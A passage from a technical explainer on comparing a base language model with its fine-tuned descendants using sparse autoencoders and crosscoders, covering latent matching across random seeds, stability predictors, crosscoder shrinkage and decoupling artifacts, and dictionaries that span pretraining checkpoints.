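| Task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, latents | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, latents |
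|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that features diverge greatly even though activations are nearly identical. This divergence may come partly from how it is measured. Suppose 90% of the squared length of every activation vector comes from a component that is the same for all tokens and unchanged by fine-tuning. If the vectors keep their length, a raw cosine of 0.96 then implies a cosine of only (0.96 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.6 for the rest of each vector. The SAE subtracts a learned bias before encoding, which can remove such a component, so 0.6 is a more relevant comparison for 0.557 than 0.96 is. Thresholds also magnify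 small changes, because a latent's activation drops to zero when its input falls from just above its threshold to just below it.

However, raw similarity does not determine latent similarity. At layer 22, the raw activations changed slightly more for tool calling than for WildJailbreak, but the latents changed much less. To find out how much of the drop in latent similarity is specific to fine-tuning, one could add random noise of the same size to the base model's activations, encode the result, and measure how far it falls.

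A variant of this procedure continues training the base SAE on the descendant's activations. Each latent keeps its index and starts from its old direction, and one measures how far that direction turns. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, did this for LLaVA-MORE, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to handle images. After training on the full sequences of image and text tokens, the adapted SAEs left an average of 3.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 5.0% for SAEs that started from random weights. The old directions hardly turned on text tokens, but they turned a long way on image tokens in the early layers, where a shared index is a much less reliable sign that two latents represent the same feature.

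Naghashyar and colleagues looked for adapted features among the quarter of latents whose directions had turned the most. A quarter of the latents will always meet that criterion, even if fine-tuning changed nothing. Extra SAE training can also turn a latent's direction without any change in the model. A good control is to continue training the same SAE on the base model's activations, using the same text.

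### Training one SAE for each checkpoint

To give new features their own latents, one can train a separate SAE on each checkpoint:

1. Train both SAEs on the same text, with the same settings.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder column of one SAE and every decoder column of the other, and do the same for the encoder rows.
3. Solve the assignment problem for each set of similarities.
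4. Accept the pairs that exceed a threshold, commonly 0.7.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value of the cosine in step 2, but the sign matters because latent activations are never negative. Two latents with opposite decoder columns therefore push the reconstruction in opposite directions and should not count as the same feature.

The main problem with this procedure is that two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same activations from an MLP of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 30% of the latents met this criterion.

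In later studies, the share of overlapping features ranged from almost none to a large majority. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each latent has a similar one in another run.

| Study | Model and SAE | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | encoder and decoder agree, both at least 0.7 | 30% shared |
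| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | the same | 42% shared |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 latents, k = 64 | decoder at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64% stable |
| Lim and colleagues | the same, k = 128 | the same | 56% stable |
| Lim and colleagues | the same, k = 256 | the same | 3% stable |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents, k = 64 | decoder at least 0.7 | average probability about 0.75 |

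The rows use different criteria, so they do not rank the models. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, overlap fell with more latents or a larger k and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs. The near-zero result for k = 256 comes partly from latents that rarely or never fired, but only about 16% of the active latents were stable.

The accepted matches seem to be real. In 512 dimensions, the best of 8,192 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.17 with a given latent. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, no pair reached a similarity of 0.7. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidate.

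The unmatched latents are harder to interpret, but many have clear descriptions. For example, one latent in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAE responded to articles and other common words in legal language. Its description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.27. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. A single SAE therefore misses many features that another run would have found.

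Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents span much the same subspace in every run. SAEs from different seeds seem to use different axes for it. A latent that mixes two perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, which just passes the usual threshold, but one that mixes three equally does not pass. The unstable latents were also individually less important. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower firing rate.

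If the axes have turned within a shared subspace, combinations of latents should carry over better than single ones. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested this on attribution graphs, which record estimates of how strongly latents influence one another. It wrote each latent of one SAE as a nonnegative combination of latents from an SAE with a different seed, then measured how much of the first SAE's graph the translation reproduced. The score was 0.25 with one latent per combination, 0.40 with up to four, and 0.57 with up to 32, so much of the graph did not carry over even with the largest combinations. More latents can fit any direction better, so some of the improvement might also appear with a random dictionary.

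### Separating the seed from the model

An unmatched latent in a fine-tuned model may therefore reflect the SAE's random seed rather than fine-tuning. The necessary control is a second SAE trained on the base model with a different seed. Suppose the two base-model SAEs share 42% of their latents, while a base-model SAE and a fine-tuned-model SAE share 38%. The second comparison leaves 62% of latents unmatched, but 58% would have been unmatched without any fine-tuning. Only the four-point difference is evidence of a change in the model, and it does not identify which latents changed.

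To find individual latents, one can train several SAEs on each checkpoint and look for latents that appear in nearly every SAE trained on the descendant and in none trained on the base model. This should be feasible for many features because Gerasimov and colleagues found a distribution with two peaks, in which many latents recur in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

Training so many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues used six statistics of a single TopK SAE to predict which latents would be stable. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the predictor ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single statistic was how close a latent lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Contrary to what they expected, latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on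 Pythia-410M, and somewhat less well on GPT-2 after adjustment for the different scales of the statistics. The predictor can help researchers choose which latents to examine, but a latent's stability does not prove that fine-tuning created it.

### Training one dictionary on both checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by learning a single set of latents for both checkpoints. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the procedure for a base model and its chat version:

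1. Run the same text through both models and collect pairs of activation vectors, h_base and h_chat.
2. Encode each pair into one list of latent activations, f.
3. Reconstruct each model's vector from f using that model's own decoder, so that latent j contributes f_j·d_j,base to one and f_j·d_j,chat to the other.
4. Train everything to reduce both reconstruction errors while keeping few latents active.
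5. Compare the two decoder columns of each latent.

The angle between the two columns shows how far the feature's direction has turned, and the ratio of their lengths plays the role of the scale factor in a map PD. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) expresses the lengths as

R = ‖d_base‖/(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖),

where "chat" stands for any fine-tuned model. This is near 1 for a feature found only in the base model, near 0 for one found only in the descendant, and near 0.5 for a shared one. R does not depend on the latent's arbitrary scale.

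The main failure is that a latent can look specific to one model when both models have the feature. Minder and colleagues trace this to the L1 penalty, f_j(‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖), which causes two kinds of error.

In the first, which they call Complete Shrinkage, the penalty shrinks the weaker of the two columns to zero. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1, the feature has length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and the penalty has weight 0.4. For a feature of length a, the best decoder length s minimises (a − s)² + 0.4s, which gives s = a − 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The chat column then has length 0.8 and the base column has length zero, so the feature looks new even though fine-tuning only made it stronger.

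The second, Latent Decoupling, represents one shared feature with two latents. One latent with two columns of length 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with one column of length 1, also add 2, so the penalty does not favour the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of such latents whose columns pointed in exactly the same direction.

They tested for both errors by measuring how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. For each latent, they used the same least-squares formula as for a neuron's scale factor to find the number β that brings βf_j·d_j,chat closest to h_base. They then divided this β by the corresponding number for h_chat. A ratio near 0 supports the chat-only label, and a ratio near 1 means that the feature is equally present in both models. Applying the test separately to the base model's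 reconstruction and to its reconstruction error distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage.

In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, but most failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the largest contributions across a batch of text, made few such errors. It does not penalise length directly, and giving a shared feature two latents uses two of the limited number of contributions it can keep.

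The researchers also added chat-specific contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the selected latents with the most chat-specific norms closed 50% of the gap in predictions near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. For the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by their norms didn't identify the important ones. Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Over full responses, the reconstruction error contained at least as much of that difference as the latents did.

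Crosscoders can also miss real differences between models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* tested BatchTopK crosscoders on artificial data with known features and found that they learned features exclusive to one model later than shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the exclusive features but also produced more false ones.

The crosscoder is also limited by using the same latent activation for both models. Suppose a feature for the word "cheap" also starts firing on "affordable" after fine-tuning. A single latent cannot represent this change, because it would have to fire on "affordable" in only one of the models. The crosscoder may instead add a chat-only latent for "affordable", even though the model has reused an old direction. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation, since their crosscoder cannot distinguish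 a new feature from an old one that fires on different inputs.

### Dictionaries that span pretraining

One dictionary can also cover several checkpoints from the same training run. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2. For checkpoints far apart in training, the increase reached about 0.35 and more latents never fired.

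In *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026), He, Shen and colleagues extended this to three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, with 32 checkpoints of each. They fitted the dictionary to weights instead of activations, using the rows of the unembedding matrix. Each row belongs to the same vocabulary token throughout training, so the rows need no matching. Each feature has one activation per token, shared by all checkpoints, and a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. Whether a feature counts as active at a checkpoint depends on its activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vector there, so it can appear or fade during training while its index stays the same.

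Each feature again has an arbitrary positive scale, so He and colleagues divide its decoder's length by the maximum and interpret only the shape of the curve over time. The dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variance. In Pythia, the features changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, and the same window appeared in 20 of 21 dictionaries with different settings.

The histories of individual features were less robust. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, compared with 0.02% in a dictionary fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards. A feature's apparent history therefore depends on which checkpoints the dictionary covers, even when its index never changes.

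### Choosing between neurons and latents

For the MLP of a lightly fine-tuned model, matching neurons is the better place to start. It requires no training, does not depend on a random seed, and assigns each part of the change to a particular neuron. An SAE is more useful in the residual stream, where the coordinates have no special role in the model's function, and for MLP neurons that have partly changed but have no better match. In the French and JavaScript example, SAE latents could show which response is missing after neuron matching has found the neuron.

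The SAE's reconstruction error limits how small a change it can reveal. If a permutation with scaling leaves 3% of a layer's variance unexplained between two checkpoints, and an SAE leaves 10% unexplained on the base model alone, most of the difference between the checkpoints could lie in the part the SAE discards. The latents may still help describe a change, but they cannot be used to show that nothing else changed. Encoding the difference between the two checkpoints' matched activations does not solve this, because the SAE was not trained to reconstruct differences.

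Rare features are the hardest to match using latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, unstable latents fired on about 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A feature that responds only to an unusual trigger phrase may therefore have a latent in one SAE and none in another. If the phrase is known, comparing matched neurons directly on the tokens where it occurs avoids this error.
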